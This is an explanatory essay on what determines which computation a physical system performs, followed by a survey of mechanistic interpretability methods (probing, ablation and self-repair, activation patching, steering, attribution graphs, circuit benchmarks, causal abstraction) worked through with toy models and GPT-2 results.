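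The system around the device can help settle which function it computes, but does not always do so. Suppose each input is high when one of a machine's two safety guards is closed, and the machine's motor runs when the output is high. The device can be described as an AND gate, because the motor runs only if both guards are closed, or as an OR gate, because the motor stops if either guard is open. The surroundings determine which voltage makes the motor run, but not whether a running motor counts as 1. They help more when other equipment uses the voltages as digits, for instance when a screen displays a row of them as a decimal number.

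In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues instead that what a device's states represent determines what it computes. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about what determines the states' content. Some think it depends partly on things outside the system, so a chip connected to a real weather service and an identical chip connected to a simulated one could be running different computations even if every voltage were the same. Frances Egan avoids this result by holding that the relevant content is mathematical, and so is the same in physical duplicates. A more basic objection to the whole approach is that computer scientists define and study many computations without assuming that they represent anything.

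There may also be no need to settle which gate it is. If both inputs are high and someone pulls one of them low, the output goes low. On the AND reading, changing a 1 to a 0 has changed the output to 0, and on the OR reading, changing a 0 to a 1 has changed the output to 1. Both readings describe the same physical event and lead to the same predictions. Either one seems sufficient for an investigator who wants to know which state led to which action, as long as the investigator keeps to it, though this would not settle what a state means.

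The gate example is also a much weaker challenge than Putnam's rock. Swapping 0 and 1 renames the values, but the inputs and outputs stay in the same places and the same inputs affect the same outputs. Putnam's method names whole states of the rock and ignores any causal relations between its parts.

### The causal structure of a simulating computer

Some supporters of integrated information theory conclude, more radically, that a computer's program causes nothing, however carefully someone maps it to the hardware. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared small systems of on-off units with a basic computer that simulated them. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, describe one of these comparisons, in which a computer with 117 logic gates exactly reproduces the behaviour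 of a system with four.

The theory measures how far a system is causally one thing rather than several. The calculation starts from a table of the probabilities that each state of the system will lead to each other state. The next step is to calculate how much of what the system's current state specifies about its causes and effects would be lost if the system were divided into parts. φ is the loss from the division that makes the least difference. If some division loses nothing, φ is zero, and the theory treats the system as only a collection of parts.

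The four-gate system had a φ above zero and formed a single whole. The computer as a whole had a φ of zero. Some pieces of it, such as its memory registers and its clock, had values above zero, but their causal structures were simple and would have been the same whichever system the computer was simulating. Tononi and colleagues conclude that the computer as a whole causes nothing, and that causation occurs only in many separate chains among small components, such as the transistors in one register. Findlay and colleagues infer that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour without having the person's experiences.

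The wiring of a general-purpose computer stays the same when its program changes. The connections between a neural network's units are usually weights in memory, not separate wires, so even a perfect circuit diagram of a graphics chip would not show which units affect a weather forecast. This might not hold for every machine. Tononi and colleagues set aside fully neuromorphic computers, which imitate the structure of a brain in hardware, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that an artificial silicon brain could have a causal structure very similar to a natural one.

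Concluding that the computer as a whole causes nothing is a much larger step, which relies on the theory's principle that only something that exists "for itself", as a unified whole, can be a cause. People who identify causes by intervening on a system need not accept this principle.

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits that operate the same electronic tollbooth and whose eight functional states match one to one. One circuit has feedback and a φ above zero, while the other has no feedback and a φ of zero. The difference comes from the three-bit codes the designers chose for the states. Supporters of integrated information theory can fairly answer that the two codes led to physically different circuits, and that φ is supposed to describe the circuits. But then φ does not indicate which computation a circuit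 performs, since both perform the same one.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) responds to Findlay and colleagues by looking for the computation in the system's own structure, so that it does not depend on an observer's interpretation. Chalmers's conditions offer one way to do this. The 117-gate computer would probably meet them for the four-gate system if it stores the values of P, Q, R and S in separate places and updates each by the right rule. If P affects Q in the four-gate system, overwriting the stored value of P could then change the next value the computer calculates for Q, even though φ for the whole computer is zero.

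## Experiments that read and change internal states

Researchers also study language models by reading the stored numbers, or by overwriting one and watching which others change. Both kinds of experiment assume the engineers' mapping from voltages to numbers, so their results are about the numbers.

A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream shows how the methods differ. Component $a$ writes $(2, 0)$ to the stream and component $b$ writes $(1, 1)$. The score for calling a weather tool is the first number minus the second. The stream ends at $(3, 1)$, which gives a score of 2.

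### Reading information with a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and labels each prompt with a property such as "asks about the weather". The simplest probe is a linear classifier,

$$P(\text{weather} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + c)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The researcher adjusts $w$ and $c$ until the probe fits the labelled prompts, then measures its accuracy on new ones.

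The toy model shows how an accurate probe can rely on information that the model never uses. Suppose $b$ writes $(1, 1)$ for weather questions and $(0, 0)$ for everything else, while $a$ always writes $(2, 0)$. The two numbers in the stream add up to 4 for weather questions and 2 for other prompts, so a probe that adds them always identifies weather questions correctly. But the score is 2 either way, because $b$ raises both numbers equally and the score subtracts one from the other.

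The residual stream of a language model can hold a lot of information like this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore treats carrying information as only one of three conditions that a state must meet to represent something. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself. If a state stores two numbers, a probe that can multiply can output their product, even if the model never multiplies them.

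### Direct contributions to a score

Direct logit attribution is the method of splitting a logit into direct contributions from each component. For token $t$, the logit is

$$z_t = \sum_i w_t^\top c_i + \text{constant}$$

where $c_i$ is what component $i$ wrote and $w_t$ is the direction that determines the token's score. Just before this step, the model divides the stream by a number that reflects its overall size, an operation called layer normalization. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, hold this divisor fixed for a given input so that the contributions add up.

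In the toy model the direction is $(1, -1)$, so $a$ contributes 2 and $b$ contributes 0. The method needs only one ordinary run and describes that run accurately. It leaves out indirect effects and does not show what the model would have done without a given component.

### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component by replacing its output and recomputing everything downstream. Researchers can replace the output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with its output on some other prompt (resample ablation). The change in the score measures the component's total effect, including its influence on later components.

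Now add a backup component to the toy model that writes $(1.5, 0)$ only when $a$ is missing.

| Removed | $a$ writes | $b$ writes | Backup writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| $a$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| Backup | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| $a$ and backup | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing $a$ lowers the score by only 0.5, although its direct contribution was 2. Removing the backup alone has no effect, so someone who tested one component at a time would conclude that $a$ matters a little and that the backup doesn't matter. Removing both lowers the score by 2.

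Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed component's direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta z - \Delta D = -0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$$

The numbers 2 and 0.5 are both correct, but they measure different things. The first is what $a$ contributed in the actual run, which was the whole score. The second is how much the score would have fallen without $a$, since the model would still have reached 1.5. To measure the actual contribution, an investigator can remove $a$ while holding the backup at its actual value of $(0, 0)$, as Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation allows. The score then falls by the full 2.

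### Self-repair in language models

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it usually continues with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads behind this behaviour. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. Three of the heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Eight others seemed to take over when the name movers were missing.

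Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well this substitution works. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 2.57. Removing all three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers and also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. This is better evidence of substitution than the rise alone, because it shows that the margin depended on the backups' response.

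To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong, Lu and colleagues compare how much a head matters before and after the main heads are gone. For head $u$ and a set of main heads $S$, the score is

$$\text{growth}_u = E(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - E(\text{removing } u \text{ alone})$$

where $E$ measures the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. In the toy model, the backup's effect on the tool score grows from 0 to 1.5. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head. The best method that looked only at the intact model managed 67%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

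However, the eight backups do not all behave alike. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that three had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another lowered the margin by 0.36 when the name movers were present but raised it by 0.24 without them.

In earlier work on self-repair, Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in several model families with outputs from unrelated text. They found that the models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

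Some of this compensation needs no backup at all. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta D$$

Suppose the logit was 20, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor falls so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.4 - 0.51 = -0.11$, so a 2% rescaling offsets most of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they consider this only a rough guide.

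Compensation can also occur because later parts of a model routinely cancel some of what earlier parts write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in GPT-2 small that contribute to self-repair in this way. They normally lower the logits of names they attend to, but attend less to the correct name once the name movers are removed.

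"Self-repair" is a slightly misleading name. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but came to think that much of the effect might be a by-product of pushing a model into states it would never normally reach.

### Patching in two directions

Zeros and averages may be unlike anything a component normally outputs. Activation patching avoids this by using a state from another real input. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe three runs of the model: one on the original prompt, one on a comparison prompt that lacks the feature of interest, and a repeat of one of these with a single state copied in from the other.

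Copying a comparison state into the original run is called noising, and it tests whether the original state was necessary for the output. Copying the original state into the comparison run is called denoising, and it tests whether that state is sufficient to bring the output back. If $Y(x, M(x'))$ is the score on prompt $x$ when component $M$ has the state it would have on prompt $x'$, the two effects are

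$$\text{noising} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

$$\text{denoising} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x', M(x'))$$

Noising and denoising can give very different results. Suppose the comparison prompt in the toy model is a request for a joke, for which $a$ writes $(0, 0)$, and the backup acts only on weather questions. Noising $a$ lowers the score on the weather question from 2 to 1.5, an effect of 0.5. Denoising puts $(2, 0)$ into the joke run, where the backup does not compensate, and raises the score from 0 to 2.

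Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. The interaction is $-1.5$ in the toy model. They also found a negative interaction for one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which had the largest denoising effect of any head (2.58) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.29).

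Denoising can also miss components that matter. Nine heads in the same circuit help the model detect that a name has occurred twice. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. Restoring the output of one of these heads has little effect if the comparison prompt contains no repeated name and the heads that would use the signal receive no other useful input. A state can therefore be necessary without being sufficient, or the other way around, and each kind of patching tests only one of these properties.

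### The choice of comparison input

A patching result always describes a difference between two inputs. If an investigator compares "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with "What is the weather in Oslo?", patching will pick out states that determine the city but miss most of those that determine the choice of tool, because those are nearly the same for both prompts. Comparing the Tokyo question with "Tell me a joke about Tokyo" would do roughly the reverse. Both comparisons are valid, but neither alone justifies a claim to have found "the state behind the call".

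Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the choice of comparison prompts can greatly change which attention heads rank as important. When they compared prompts about Mary and John with prompts that used three different names, the second most important head by noising was one that helps detect repetition. When the comparison prompts only swapped the two names, that head was not in the top 26, because both prompts contained a repeated name.

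The comparison also affects how far the two directions of patching agree. With swapped names, the rankings from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. With three different names it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The researchers explain this with a bound on the interaction:

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

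Here $\delta_M$ is how much changing the prompt alters the component, $\delta_B$ is how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, and $\nabla^2 \Psi$ measures how sharply the later computation curves. Interactions are small when the two prompts are nearly alike or when the later layers behave almost linearly.

Some older experiments used random noise instead of a second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), adding noise to the repeated name reduced the probability of the correct answer from 48% to 13%. Researchers who use noise don't have to choose a comparison prompt, but the noise can create internal states that no prompt would produce.

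### From single effects to circuits

Patching every connection in a large model takes too long, since each one needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in a state changes:

$$m(h') - m(h) \approx (h' - h)^\top \nabla_h m(h)$$

The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same from the original state $h$ to the comparison state $h'$. Suppose the toy backup switches on gradually, starting when the first number that $a$ writes falls below 1 and reaching 1.5 when that number falls to 0. At the original value of 2, a small change in $a$ does not activate the backup, so the gradient is 1. The method therefore predicts that removing $a$ will lower the score by 2, when the actual drop is 0.5.

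Integrated gradients, a common improvement, averages the gradient at several points along the path. The gradient is 1 at 1.75 and 1.25, and $-0.5$ at 0.75 and 0.25, where the backup gains more than $a$ loses. The average is 0.25, which gives the correct drop of 0.5. In a real model, a few points will rarely give an exact answer, but they can detect compensation that a single gradient misses.

Researchers then keep the connections with the largest effects and call the result a circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measure how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the full network $N$ with

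$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a difference between two logits and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. This quantity, called faithfulness, is 1 when the circuit does as well as the whole network.

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit something important. In the toy model, $a$ alone gives a score of 2, so its faithfulness is 1. But a researcher relying on this circuit would predict a score of 0 after removing $a$, while the full model gives 1.5. The effects of patching separate groups of heads also do not sum to the effect of patching them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by about 4.8. The other heads help the model when the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name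 when the circuit is patched.

A task does not always have a single circuit. Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model must continue a sequence it has already seen. They used ACDC, an automated method that tries removing connections one at a time and discards those whose removal makes little difference. When they varied how common the words in the sequence were, ACDC produced visibly different circuits, 75 in all across five models. Yet connections that ACDC had selected only for rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance.

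The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests were not simply too weak. When several routes can do the same job, small chance differences in the search may determine which ones it keeps. A connection's absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the connection played no part.

### Steering

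Steering changes a state without copying it from another run. The researcher chooses a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$ and replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. A common way to obtain the vector is to average the difference between states on two kinds of prompt:

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-}) \right)$$

In the study of tool calls and verbs, Gong and colleagues computed such a vector from 300 pairs of coding requests. After adjusting its length, they added it while the model processed requests involving web searches, databases and email. The model began a tool call every time, while a random vector of the same length changed none of its decisions. The random vector served as a control, because any large enough disturbance might alter an output.

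As with the vector that redirected the Tokyo request, changing the output by adding a vector does not show that the model uses that direction without intervention. Adding $(0, -2)$ to the toy model's stream raises the tool score from 2 to 4, although none of the model's components ever writes a negative second number to the stream.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

All these methods require a decision about which parts of the network to test. Heads and single numbers are convenient units, but each may be involved in several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that try to find better units by rewriting a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

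$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and its strength $f_i$ is zero for most inputs. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and label it accordingly, for example as "weather". A transcoder has the same form but predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input, so its features can replace the block's computation.

An attribution graph, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, joins such features into a diagram of one response. The researchers first replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which gives a replacement model. They then run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention shares and normalization divisors at the values they had in that run. With these fixed, a feature's influence on a later feature is linear:

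$$\text{influence of } s \text{ on } t = f_s \; d_s^\top A\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the direction feature $t$ responds to, and $A$ is the fixed path between them. The researchers draw the strongest influences as arrows leading from the prompt's words to the output token.

Transcoders are imperfect, so the researchers add an error term for each block, equal to the block's true output minus the transcoder's. Suppose component $a$ is a feed-forward block that writes $(2, 0)$, and its transcoder has two active features that write $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.3)$. The error is then $(0.5, -0.3)$. The features contribute 1.5 and $-0.3$ to the tool score, and the error contributes 0.8. The total of 2 is correct, but 40% of it comes from the error term, which has no label and no arrows leading into it.

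The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives the original output for this prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the graph is right. The transcoders could reach the same output by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as faithful to a model's own mechanism only if it matches the model's intermediate states, rather than just its outputs. To check a graph, researchers have to change the states in the original model that correspond to a feature and see whether the predicted effects follow.

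Because the method fixes the attention shares, a graph can show that information moved from "Tokyo" to the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Tokyo". The graph also omits inactive features, so the toy backup would not appear in a graph of the normal run. The method describes one prompt at a time, so a route that explains one tool call may not explain the next.

It is also unclear whether sparse features are better units of analysis than single entries of the state vector. Mueller and colleagues tested whether swapping selected features between two prompts changed the answer as a simple hypothesis predicted. They used easy science questions and Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights. For the variable representing the answer, swaps succeeded 70% of the time with features from a public sparse autoencoder, 82% with single entries of the state vector, and 88% with distributed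 alignment search, which learns directions specifically for the hypothesis. The result applies to particular autoencoders and tasks, but it is a reason not to assume that a feature with a convincing label is the unit the model uses.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that adding nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search raised its average success from 58% to 70% for one variable, the country in which a city lies. They warn that more flexible methods like this may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, which is also a problem with powerful probes.

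### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so researchers also test their methods on networks built to contain a known one. They write a short program and compile it into the weights of a transformer. Because compiled weights look unnatural, they then train a second network to carry out the same steps in the same places with more ordinary weights. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 networks with known circuits. In its early comparisons, ACDC did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients, and better than a method that learns which parts to switch off.

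Mueller and colleagues trained a similar network for the Mary and John task and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should average 0.5. For ordinary models, they measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. The table gives their results for the same task, including results for a learned mask, which is trained to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the output.

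| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

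Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit, which is surprising because the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that the method tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are missing. The second explanation fits the toy backup, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the gradient methods also score connections separately. The test included only one such network, so the low score may not be typical.

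Later in 2025, Arad and colleagues reported small improvements from averaging several methods and from discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples. No method was best in every test. One new method matched or beat earlier ones on most tasks but did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 (lower is better).

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that a method can rank a network's connections well and still select a poor circuit. On 16 networks with known circuits, ACDC and integrated gradients reached median ranking scores of about 0.98. But when each method could select no more connections than the true circuit contained, every method found less than 60% of the true connections in the median network.

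The two results are compatible because true connections are rare. The median circuit contained 5.7% of all connections. In a network with 1,000 connections, that would be 57 true connections and 943 false ones. A method could rank the average true connection above 95% of the false ones and still place about 47 false ones ahead of it.

A method can preserve a network's behaviour and still select the wrong connections. One method that learns a mask ranked second at preserving the networks' outputs, but when it selected as many connections as the true circuit contains, only half of them were correct in the median network.

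Ordinary language models are probably even harder than these benchmarks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs of the kind used to build the benchmarks and found practically no interactions between components in 99 of them. A method could do well on such programs without having to handle backup components.

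## Tests of whether a network runs a stated algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network affect an output, but not what those parts compute. To test what they compute, researchers write down an algorithm, propose which part of the network represents each of its variables, and change those parts to see whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. A successful test can support a fuller claim about a tool call, for example that an internal state caused the system to call the weather tool because that state recorded the topic of the request.

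The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network always have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard express this with an equation of the form

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network under an intervention $i$, and $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the matching intervention. The function $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

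### A network that compares two pairs

In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "same" or "different". The correct answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs (AABB) or within neither (ABCD), and "different" if they match within only one (AABC). Psychologists have given the task to young children and chimpanzees to test abstract reasoning. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second pair does, and it answers "same" if the two variables are equal.

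Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand that runs this algorithm on inputs of four 0s and 1s. Its units use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The first hidden layer is

$$h = \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)\big]$$

If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. The units $h_3$ and $h_4$ do the same for the second pair. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, so that each is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The second hidden layer and the output are then

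$$u = \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(p - q),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(q - p),\ p,\ q\big]$$

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 0.99\,u_3 - 0.99\,u_4)$$

An output of 0 means "same", and anything above 0 means "different".

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches, so the algorithm returns "different". If an investigator sets $B_2$ to "no match", neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm returns "same" instead. To make the corresponding change in the network, the investigator sets $h_3$ and $h_4$ to (1, 0), the values they would have if the second pair were 1 and 0.

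| | Ordinary run | After setting $h_3$ and $h_4$ to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | different | same |
| Algorithm's answer | different | same |

The minus signs in the output formula are essential. With +0.99 in both places, the output would be 1.99 in the ordinary run and 1.98 after the change, and the network would answer "different" both times.

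The comparison depends on an alignment map, which matches parts of the network's state to variables of the algorithm. Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ together stand for $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ for $B_2$. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) shows that any alignment of this kind combines three operations. It ignores some of the network's variables, such as the second hidden layer, and groups others together, such as $h_3$ and $h_4$. It also merges values that are equivalent in the algorithm, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both mean "no match".

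The change to $h_3$ and $h_4$ is an interchange intervention, which is another name for activation patching. The input that receives the copied values is the base, and the input that supplies them is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\, s \in X} \big[\, N_{s \to b} = A_{s \to b} \,\big]$$

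$X$ is the set of inputs, and $N_{s \to b}$ and $A_{s \to b}$ are the answers after a swap from source $s$ into base $b$. The bracket is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. The matching network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 swaps for $B_2$, and the two answers agree on all of them.

A bad alignment map lowers this score even when the network makes no mistakes. Suppose an investigator took $h_3$ alone to stand for $B_2$. That unit is 0 both when the second pair matches and when the pair is (0, 1). The network would then give the predicted answer after only 176 of the 256 swaps, or 69%, although its ordinary accuracy is still 100%.

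### Variables spread across several units

Units in trained networks are seldom so tidy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its two hidden units each mix both inputs:

$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ$$

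The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose an investigator assumes that $h_1$ stands for the first input and copies its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). Under that assumption, the answer should become "true", but the sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so it stays "false". The investigator might conclude that the network has no separate record of its first input.

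That conclusion would be wrong. Rotating the hidden vector 20 degrees in the opposite direction makes its first coordinate exactly $x_1$ and its second exactly $x_2$. If the investigator copies the first coordinate of the rotated vector and then rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. For one variable, the intervention is

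$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P R\, h_{\text{source}} + (I - P) R\, h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable. The method uses gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, to adjust $R$ until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose a layer and the number of coordinates, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the number.

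Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on the hierarchical equality task and tested the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. In a network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation scored 100% in the first hidden layer, while a search over groups of whole units scored only 60%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. In the third layer, even the best rotation scored 50%. A rival algorithm that stores the first object and makes all the comparisons in the final step scored about 50% everywhere, so the method does not give every hypothesis a high score.

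Another of their experiments shows that a perfect score can be misleading. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Distributed alignment search found 256 coordinates that behaved exactly like a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But the researchers could split those coordinates into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The state therefore seems to have contained "taxi" and "car", and later layers could have compared them. The same test for the first object's identity inside the equality network's $B_1$ gave an accuracy of 51%, which suggests that this network had already computed the match by then.

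### When a map can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a circuit to show what a map without that restriction can do. In the circuit, $D_1$ records whether the first pair of inputs matches but has no connection to the output. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and passes it on. No part of the circuit stores whether the second pair matches.

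A map can still calculate $B_2$ from $D_1$ and $D_2$. $B_2$ equals the final answer when $D_1$ is "match" and has the opposite value when $D_1$ is "no match". With this map, the circuit counts as running the algorithm, and every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit, but the counterparts are elaborate. For example, to set $B_1$ to "match", an investigator must fix $D_1$ and also rewrite the rule for $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair.

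In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a theorem extends this to almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. Some alignment map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly on interchange interventions, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs could be listed one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts.
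2. Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm a place.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The map can work roughly like an enormous lookup table. Each input produces a different state, so the map can use the state to determine what value each of the algorithm's variables should have. Every output can also be reached from at least one state, so when a swap should produce a particular answer, the map can convert the swapped variables into a state that gives that answer.

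The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second assumption if they compute with unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument about the rock. The theorem holds even for algorithms with several separate variables and covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. But the map calculates the variables from whole layers of the network, which would violate Chalmers's requirement of separate physical regions.

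Proving that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The first used the network's own units, the second could rotate the state, and the third was a reversible neural network that could bend and stretch the state in complicated ways. On a trained equality network, rotations did worse in deeper layers, as in the earlier study, but the reversible networks gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. The apparent finding that $B_1$ and $B_2$ were in the first layer and not the third therefore depended on the choice of map.

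They also tried networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. The flexible maps still reached over 80% on small random equality networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already found in 2023 that rotations scored above chance on random networks with very large hidden layers.

Results for language models were more extreme. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, on sentences like the ones about Mary and John. The algorithm they looked for had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person giving something was the first or second named. Flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million weights. They also did well, though not as well, on the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task.

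These networks fail the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem alone does not explain the result. The map probably learned the task. A random transformer still gives different states for different sentences, so a powerful enough map can read the order of the names from the state and choose a new state that produces the right name. A high score would then reflect what the map can do with the network's states and provide very little evidence about how the network uses them.

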